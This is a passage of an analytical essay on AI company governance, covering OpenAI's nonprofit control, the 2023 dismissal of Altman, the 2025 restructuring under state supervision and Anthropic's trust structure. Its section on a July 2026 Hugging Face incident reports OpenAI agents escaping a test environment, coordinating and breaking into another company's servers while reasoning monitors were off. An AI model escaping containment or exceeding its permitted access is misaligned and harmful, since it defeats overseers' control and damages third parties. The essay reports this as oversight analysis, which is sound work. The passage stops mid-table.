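OpenAI's stated goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A month before the launch, Altman emailed Musk a more specific plan. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule. This safety commitment was well designed because it specified both the decision and who had to make it. The published emails don't show whether the founders adopted the plan.

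In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would decide when a project had met this condition.

Donating to a nonprofit does not give the donor shares or votes. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, puts Musk's donations at $38 million. His influence at OpenAI came from being co-chair and from the possibility that he would stop giving.

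### The quarrel over control, 2017–2018

In February 2016 Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that massive clusters of machines "play a less important role". By June 2017 he thought 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to link hundreds of processors, so that one experiment could be a hundred times bigger without taking much longer. Google had far more processors than OpenAI.

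That July, Sutskever asked for 5,000 graphics processors instead of 600. They would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. Ten billion dollars was more than 250 times what Musk gave.

The founders began to discuss forming a profit-making company. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting that month, Musk said that the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right now. According to messages from Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI, Musk then asked for 50% to 60% of the shares. He also wanted to be chief executive. In September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose.

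Musk's plan for the board gave him four seats and the other founders three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as investors and independent directors joined, until he had about a quarter of the votes on a board of sixteen. But each new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors. Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked the new directors who were supposed to reduce his share of the votes.

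Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. But on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that they doubted he would give it up later, whatever his current intentions. They questioned Altman's motives and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They admitted that they had not raised the question of control sooner because they hoped for a financial return within two or three years.

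Musk had told Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual. Musk turned out to be right in November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman, and he was reinstated within days.

Musk replied nine minutes after their email, saying he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and he proposed making it part of Tesla, his car company, with a budget of a billion dollars. The staff did not want to work for Tesla. Musk left the board in February, and in December he wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

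Musk says Altman and Brockman took money he had given to a charity and used it to build a business for their own benefit. He testified that by late 2022 he feared Altman was trying to "steal the charity", PBS reported. OpenAI says Musk agreed to a profit-making company and left because he couldn't run it. Altman testified that Musk had wanted long-term control. Quartz reported Altman's testimony that when the other founders asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died, Musk suggested that his children might inherit it.

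The emails mostly support OpenAI on the question of control, but Musk's complaint about the charity is harder to dismiss. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports Sutskever's testimony that he knew of no promise to Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. But Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had the same worry in March 2018, when he heard of OpenAI's commercial plans. He wondered whether the big donors knew, and couldn't imagine that they had paid OpenAI to gather talent and then "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

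The founders argued that they needed investors' money to pay for computing power. The judge asked Sutskever whether the technology could have become powerful without a lot of capital, and he said the difference was like that between an ant and a cat. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, accepted that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing, but testified that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (Piedmont Exedra). She has a point if the mission was to make AI safe. But the founders had decided that they had to build AGI themselves, which required a funder much richer than their donors.

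### A capped-profit company

In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff and work into a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors, and only a minority of them could have a financial interest in it. OpenAI warned investors that they might lose everything, that the mission came before profit, and that they should view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

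OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get money from that investor's share of the profits only if the share exceeded $1 billion.

OpenAI expected to cap later investors' returns at a lower multiple. Even so, Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to make money mainly by selling cloud computing, which the cap did not apply to.

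In a January 2023 memo, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the company's total investment of $13 billion. GeekWire reports that a footnote in the memo showed a 20% annual increase from 2025. If that increase applied to the profit cap, as seems likely, the cap would have doubled in about four years. The cap was a promise about who would get the profits if OpenAI became very successful, and it did nothing to slow a risky release.

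On paper, OpenAI's directors had more power than those at Ben & Jerry's, who could not direct the company's money or staff. But they knew little about what OpenAI was doing. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, found out from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this "extremely concerning", while Toner was used to the board being poorly informed. Altman said that the product used existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release.

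ChatGPT may well have fallen outside Altman's 2015 rule, since few people would have called it a danger to humanity. The directors had no chance to consider whether the rule applied, because nobody told them about the launch. The nonprofit had few people who could have warned them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026.

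### What Microsoft got for its money

Microsoft had turned OpenAI down in 2017, when Musk asked for 10,000 servers for research on the video game Dota 2. It changed its mind in 2019 after Scott studied how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google. Its commitments grew as follows:

| Date | Microsoft's commitment | Terms and circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $50 million of computing over three years | OpenAI moved from Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's |
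| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option on a second billion | Exclusive cloud rights, a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, and a say over "Major Decisions" |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | Undisclosed until January 2023 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | Came after a year in which OpenAI had pursued a revenue target |

The "Major Decisions" included changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to its partners, and any merger or dissolution. They required approval from a majority of the subsidiary's limited partners, weighted by how much each had invested. Microsoft had invested 85% of the total, so it could block any of these decisions, but it had no board seat and no vote on who ran the company.

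Staged financing gave Microsoft influence over OpenAI's priorities as well. Altman wrote to Microsoft executives in February 2021 that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2022 the most-cited goal inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue. Mira Murati, later its chief technology officer, testified that Altman had called the target important for getting Microsoft's next investment. This is the pressure Weiss describes, and it came through an ordinary sales target and required no threat to the board.

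Microsoft also protected itself against losing OpenAI. In April 2022 Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, and he secured Microsoft's rights to the technology the partnership produced. If OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft could carry on with that technology and try to hire the people who had built it.

### The dismissal, day by day

By late 2023, after several departures, the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive. Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the independent directors' request, he compiled 52 pages of evidence that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec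 Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He sent it to them as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He did not send it to Altman, thinking that Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them.

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman signed Altman's dismissal and told Murati she would be interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon on Friday. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Microsoft had 10 to 15 minutes' warning. The directors had also removed Brockman from the board, and he and several researchers quit that night. Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI and to Murati.

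Nadella texted Altman on Saturday morning that he had "one idea", and by that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a subsidiary to employ Altman, ready to register on Monday. OpenAI's other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, were also campaigning for his return. Thrive had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt.

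The directors also spoke to Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said he opposed the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. Toner disputes this and denies that she arranged the call, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company collapse. One director, whom Sutskever recalled as Toner, replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of the terms investors had accepted, but it horrified people whose jobs and savings depended on OpenAI.

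On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and told the staff that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft with their colleagues. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 texts between Murati and Altman from Sunday evening to Monday morning. At about 2:30am Murati told him that things looked "directionally very bad". She also wrote that the directors did not care if everyone quit.

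On Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The number later passed 750, according to Field. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal. He later testified that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

On Tuesday, Altman texted with Microsoft's executives about possible directors. They rejected Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their ties to competitors, and that the board could have ignored his advice. He also testified that Altman had started the discussion. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board even though Smith thought he was "too risky".

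Under the settlement OpenAI announced that night, Altman returned as chief executive but not yet as a director. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Summers and Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair. The old directors won an outside investigation of the events. Microsoft got the non-voting board observer seat it had pushed for, then gave it up the following July, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

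### Why the directors dismissed Altman

The directors gave fuller reasons later. Toner testified that there was no single cause, and described "a pattern of behavior" that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune (2026)). Field lists alleged lies and omissions about subjects including OpenAI's safety processes, Altman's ownership of its start-up fund, and the release of ChatGPT.

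The evidence that safety drove the dispute is weak. Sutskever had written that Altman misled Murati about whether OpenAI's lawyer thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before an internal safety board. He heard this from Murati, did not check it with the lawyer, and said in 2025 that he didn't know whether the model had been reviewed. Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related". Shear said at the time that OpenAI's board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

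The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of two new directors, Taylor and Summers, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Altman rejoined the board the day the summary was published. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders have to rely on a summary from the company that had just reinstated him.

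Honesty with the board still matters to safety, because directors who learn about a release from social media can't enforce a rule that requires their consent. The dispute was about whether the board could supervise its chief executive, and any promise to restrain OpenAI depended on the board being able to do so.

### Investors, employees or the board's own mistakes

People who blame the investors have good evidence that the investors tried to reverse the board's decision to remove Altman. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's money and computing power, made plans within about a day to hire its staff, and discussed the new board with Altman while the old one was still in office. Nadella testified that hiring Altman's team was preferable to seeing them go to a competitor.

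The timing suggests that pressure from Microsoft and Thrive was not enough. Both were already working for Altman's return on Saturday, but the board appointed Shear on Sunday. The board gave in about a day after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave and Sutskever had changed sides. Microsoft also failed to keep Summers off the new board.

But the staff's threat depended on Microsoft. Without its job offer, hundreds of people would have been threatening to give up their shares with no single employer ready to hire them all. Nadella confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that hiring them would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the equity they had yet to receive. That is an average of more than $30 million for each of the 770 employees, although the amounts must have varied widely.

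Employees signed the letter for different reasons. Some may have wanted to protect their wealth, even at the expense of the mission, and the share sale would have turned some of that wealth into cash. Campbell testified that she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Others were loyal to Altman, or angry that the board would not explain itself.

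Sutskever's motives are just as unclear. He held about $4 billion of vested shares and testified that he had not worried about losing them. With that much at stake, he may not be the best judge of his own motives, but he had risked the same shares four days earlier when he signed Altman's dismissal. We can't separate money from loyalty without knowing whether employees with less equity were less willing to sign the employee letter, and nobody has published that.

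The board also handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had expected employees not to feel strongly about it. The directors had no public explanation ready, had not prepared Microsoft, their largest investor, and appointed Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend the decision. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati had waited to see which side would prevail without realising that her own position would help determine the outcome.

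The directors had some reason for keeping their plan secret, since they expected Altman to stop it and could hardly consult his staff or investors without alerting him. Much of their evidence came from Murati, who did not want to tell her team that she had helped cause the dismissal. A better-prepared board would have had a better chance of succeeding, but would still have needed Murati's support and computing power owned by someone else.

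The board lost because staff threatened to leave and Microsoft made that threat credible. The board's own mistakes probably explain why it lost so fast. I put much less weight on the idea that investors overrode a safety decision, because the directors hadn't made one. Delaying a single model would have harmed staff and investors far less than losing Altman, so the board might have won a dispute over a delay.

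Fried and Reiter see the episode as a case of guardians doing too much harm. They add that OpenAI may have become less safe because its most safety-minded researchers left afterwards. They count Murati among these researchers, which seems at odds with her testimony. Their paper thanks Summers, who was not a neutral reader, for his comments.

### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike announced a new Superalignment team. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over those four years.

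This safety commitment was unusually precise, but it had two loopholes. The 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so if the company tripled its computing power, the team's share of the new total would fall below 7%. OpenAI had also set no minimum for any one year, so it could give the team very little for three years and still say it would keep its promise.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for processors.

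OpenAI made the promise before the November settlement. Afterwards, managers short of processors had an obvious reason to break it. Nobody outside the company could enforce it. The new board could have insisted on it, but there is no public sign that it did. OpenAI lost some of its best-known safety researchers but suffered no other visible penalty.

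## OpenAI's restructuring and its supervision by two states, 2024–2026

OpenAI's charitable purpose had better legal protection than its Superalignment promise because the attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce it. In 2024 OpenAI set out to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but the attorneys general made the company preserve some of that control.

### The plan and its critics

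In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation and take charge of the whole business. The nonprofit would have received shares and hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science, but it would have had no more say over AI than any other minority shareholder.

The following April, Not For Private Gain, a coalition of former employees, lawyers and nonprofit groups, asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan. *An Open Letter* (2025) starts from OpenAI's legal purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and treats building AGI as only the means OpenAI chose. The coalition argued that no sum of money would serve that purpose as well as control of a leading AI company, so the nonprofit could not properly give up control at any price. It was also concerned that, while a state can enforce the duty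 a charity's directors owe the public, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission, and shareholders usually want more profit.

Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that nonprofit control, capped profits and an independent board kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The coalition asked why these safeguards had become obstacles. OpenAI (2025) answered that it needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. Investors had reportedly made recent funding conditional on removing the profit cap. This need for capital is a problem for the coalition's argument, because controlling a company that has fallen far behind would do humanity little good. But it doesn't explain why the nonprofit had to give up its votes, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 while the nonprofit still appointed every director.

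### Why two states had a say

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors, as an ordinary company does, so the law gives that job mainly to the state. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

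Neither state had signed OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and the other investors, and OpenAI could not sign away the states' power to supervise it. By contrast, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had no state official to enforce their agreement with Unilever.

State officials also have their own interests, as the Hershey case showed. The California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state. That condition also helps California keep its authority over the charity.

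Musk wanted to sue on California's behalf to enforce OpenAI's mission, but the state's attorney general denied him the relator status he needed, OpenAI's lawyers told the federal court in a *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). He went to trial with his own claims as a donor, and on 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had sued after the legal deadline. His claims therefore failed regardless of their merits, and the jury did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the mission. An appeal court would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court could reach that question. The verdict did not bind the attorneys general because they were not parties to the case.

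### The agreement of October 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, credited conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. Delaware attributed the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Jennings had reason to claim credit, but the states probably did cause the change, since OpenAI also credited them and had little reason to do so.

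Under the new plan, the nonprofit would appoint the company's directors, but those directors would still have to weigh the mission against shareholders' profits. A week later, the Not For Private Gain coalition objected in a letter, pointing out that OpenAI could fix this in the company's certificate of incorporation. The states then insisted on this change. The directors may now consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters, so on those matters they lack the wide discretion that worries Weiss.

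OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and the original plan:

| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
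| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing | Safety decisions and the choice of directors |
| What is its financial claim? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The company, subject to the controls above |

The Foundation must also agree before the company changes its mission, sells the business or weakens the Foundation's special rights. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a move out of the state. California can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. State officials can meet the company's senior managers every quarter and a committee of Foundation directors twice a year. The company must report publicly each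 year on its progress towards the mission.

California gets notice under this memorandum but has no veto, so it would have to go to court to stop a change. The memorandum sets no fines and does not bar the Foundation's board from giving up the Foundation's special shares. Directors who wanted to end nonprofit control could therefore try to do so, and California would then need to act quickly.

OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI survives in a weaker form. The company has to publish the charter containing the promise and use the charter's principles. But the coalition notes that the promise is missing from the certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the company.

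The 2024 plan seriously tested the states' power, because OpenAI's managers and investors had strong financial reasons to end nonprofit control, which predated Microsoft's investment. The states preserved the Foundation's control over safety and the choice of directors, but they let OpenAI drop the profit cap and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. This is still the clearest case so far of an outsider making an AI company keep part of an old commitment against its wishes.

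### Votes and ownership

The Foundation appoints the company's directors through special Class N shares, regardless of its 26% of the ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft owned slightly more at closing, about 27%, but it cannot appoint directors.

These percentages have since fallen. The Paypers reports that the $122 billion round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, including the new money. The new shares therefore made up about 14% of the company, and every existing stake shrank by about a seventh:

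| Holder | Share at closing, October 2025 | Estimated share after March 2026 | Power over the company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22% | Appoints every director and can remove any of them |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23% | Can vote with others to remove a director |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | 40% | Same as Microsoft |
| Buyers in the March 2026 round | – | 14% | Same as Microsoft |

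The estimates assume that existing holders bought none of the new shares and that OpenAI issued no other shares. The coalition later valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, which is consistent with the estimates, since 22% of $852 billion is about $190 billion.

The Foundation's ordinary shares help it protect a director from dismissal. Shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in twelve months. When the Foundation held 26%, about 90% of the other shares would have had to back a dismissal it opposed. At 22%, about 86% would be enough. Even if investors removed a director, the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

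These special votes may also protect OpenAI's leaders from their investors. The coalition points out that if most Foundation directors were loyal mainly to the company, the votes would simply strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering such powers, possibly to fend off a takeover by Musk.

Microsoft has other sources of influence over OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also now cover AGI, which they previously excluded.

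The end of the profit cap left the Foundation better off unless OpenAI succeeds on the enormous scale that the caps were meant for. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of the caps, so this comparison assumes they would have limited investors and staff to $1 trillion in total. If the company eventually paid out $800 billion, the Foundation would receive $208 billion from a 26% stake, compared with about $16 billion under the old terms. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the Foundation would receive $2.6 trillion, compared with at least $9 trillion under the old terms.

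The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. It could make up some of the difference, but OpenAI has not said how many shares it covers. The coalition worries that the warrant gives the people who judge whether a model is safe a reason to favour speed.

### The power to stop a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This power resembles the consent rule Altman proposed in 2015. The company must sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety decisions. California is entitled to see that contract, but OpenAI has published neither it nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. Outsiders therefore don't know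 which decisions count as safety decisions.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence came out the following spring, when Zico Kolter, the committee's chairman, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data had held up other models too, and that nobody had pushed back.

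Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomes this testimony but notes that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee asked for the delays. If nobody objected, the delays probably did the company little harm. They are good evidence that the committee does some work, but weak evidence that it could block a product the company badly needed. OpenAI has not disclosed any case where the committee refused a release outright.

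### The Foundation's first year

When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says it did this "to avoid fragmented governance". The drawback is that the same people must judge, as Foundation directors, their own work as company directors. California required annual training on the two sets of duties, which seems a modest remedy.

In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run financial companies that are OpenAI customers, to both boards. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

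Delaware had given OpenAI a year to have at least two directors who sat only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano's appointment met that requirement about seven weeks before the deadline. California's memorandum said that a "current" director would serve only on the Foundation's board, which suggests that an existing director should have given up a company seat. OpenAI's critics nevertheless accept that the appointment met the requirement.

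The *OpenAI Report Card*, which those critics published a year after the agreement, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on the company's board as well. The critics also listed directors' business ties. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. He and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which won a $20 billion OpenAI contract about two months after the agreement. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies.

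The critics also accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission statement and dissolving four safety teams in about two years. The change of wording matters less, because the memorandum holds the nonprofit to the mission stated in its certificate of incorporation. The criticism about the teams is stronger, because a committee of part-time directors depends on the company's staff to find problems.

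OpenAI's own account is much more favourable. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) called the new structure the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry and promised $25 billion, with no timetable, for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, roughly 0.02% of its holdings. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had received its new stake only two months before the year ended and could not easily sell shares in an unlisted company.

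By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to make grants, but it had no chief executive, and the coalition found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The memorandum requires the company to supply any staff the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the Foundation's board settle any disagreement. The Foundation's directors can therefore get staff for the safety committee if it lacks them.

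### Plans for a stock listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, the Associated Press reported in *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). By September, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026), Altman thought it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and had postponed the listing to 2027. In November, Brockman said OpenAI expected to be ready to go public in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

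New shareholders would dilute the Foundation's stake again, but its Class N rights would continue unless its board gave them up. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that these rights, and the safety committee's contract, will stay in force after a listing. The Paypers reports that OpenAI expects to spend $85 billion more than it takes in during 2028, so it will probably need investors' money for years. If investors demanded an end to the Class N rights, the Foundation's directors, most of whom are responsible for both the mission and the company's finances, would have to choose between the two.

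### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the coalition's report, which draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers and copying private software. OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

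OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the cyber tests three days later. The monitors that OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions binds the directors, but engineers seem to have made these decisions. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier escapes. The committee has much stronger powers than the board had when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it still can't act on problems it doesn't hear about. Its best-known power, stopping a release, would not have helped here because the models did the damage earlier, during testing.

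OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee its investigation and slowed some training. It also promised to update its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. In the framework, OpenAI had said it would specify safeguards for models with critical capabilities before any model reached that level. It rated its next model, Astra, critical for cyber operations before it had updated the framework. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and has since released Astra, so any objections the committee had did not delay the release for long.

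California's attorney general is investigating the incident. The same office enforces the state's AI safety law, so the investigation may not concern the 2025 memorandum. If it does, it will be the memorandum's first real test, because California would have to decide whether the Foundation had supervised the company properly and, if not, whether to go to court.

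## Anthropic: a trust, founders' votes and a stock listing, 2021–2026

Some of OpenAI's researchers had given up on changing the company years before the attorneys general stepped in. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. He has denied that they left because of Microsoft's investment. Arguing with someone else's vision for a company is unproductive, he has said, and people who disagree should leave with colleagues they trust and build their own.

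Leaving OpenAI gave the founders control over their research, but they needed far more money than they had, so they had to take on investors. They first tried to protect themselves with an outside trust, which now has the right to elect most of Anthropic's board. When the company listed its shares in November 2026, they also gave themselves a majority of the votes on most other matters.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

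Anthropic created the trust in 2023, at the close of its Series C funding round. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wrote that it wanted directors to balance profit against its public purpose properly when its decisions could affect people far beyond Anthropic. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. Its trustees manage it to achieve a stated aim, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people. Anthropic designed it so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company.

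There are five places for trustees. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). When Anthropic filed to list its shares, four places were taken, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, described the people in them:

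- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to help run GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October 2026.

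None of the four made a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, who did, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024, and he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, which they do through a special share called Class T. At first they could choose one director out of five, and that number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. One trigger was a finding by the board that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* pointed out that the company had reportedly raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, so the trust's appointees could probably have become a majority well before they did.

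The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026. The trust had held the right to elect four of the seven directors since February, and on 14 April Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the fourth seat. The majority lasted only a few weeks, because another of the trust's appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned in May.

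The seat was still empty in early October, when a pseudonymous LessWrong post described the company's structure (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for at least four months after the trust first gained a majority, Amodei and the two other directors chosen by shareholders could have outvoted the trust's appointees. There is no public evidence that they did.

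### Five kinds of share

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company described its governance as "novel" and set out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote |
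| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
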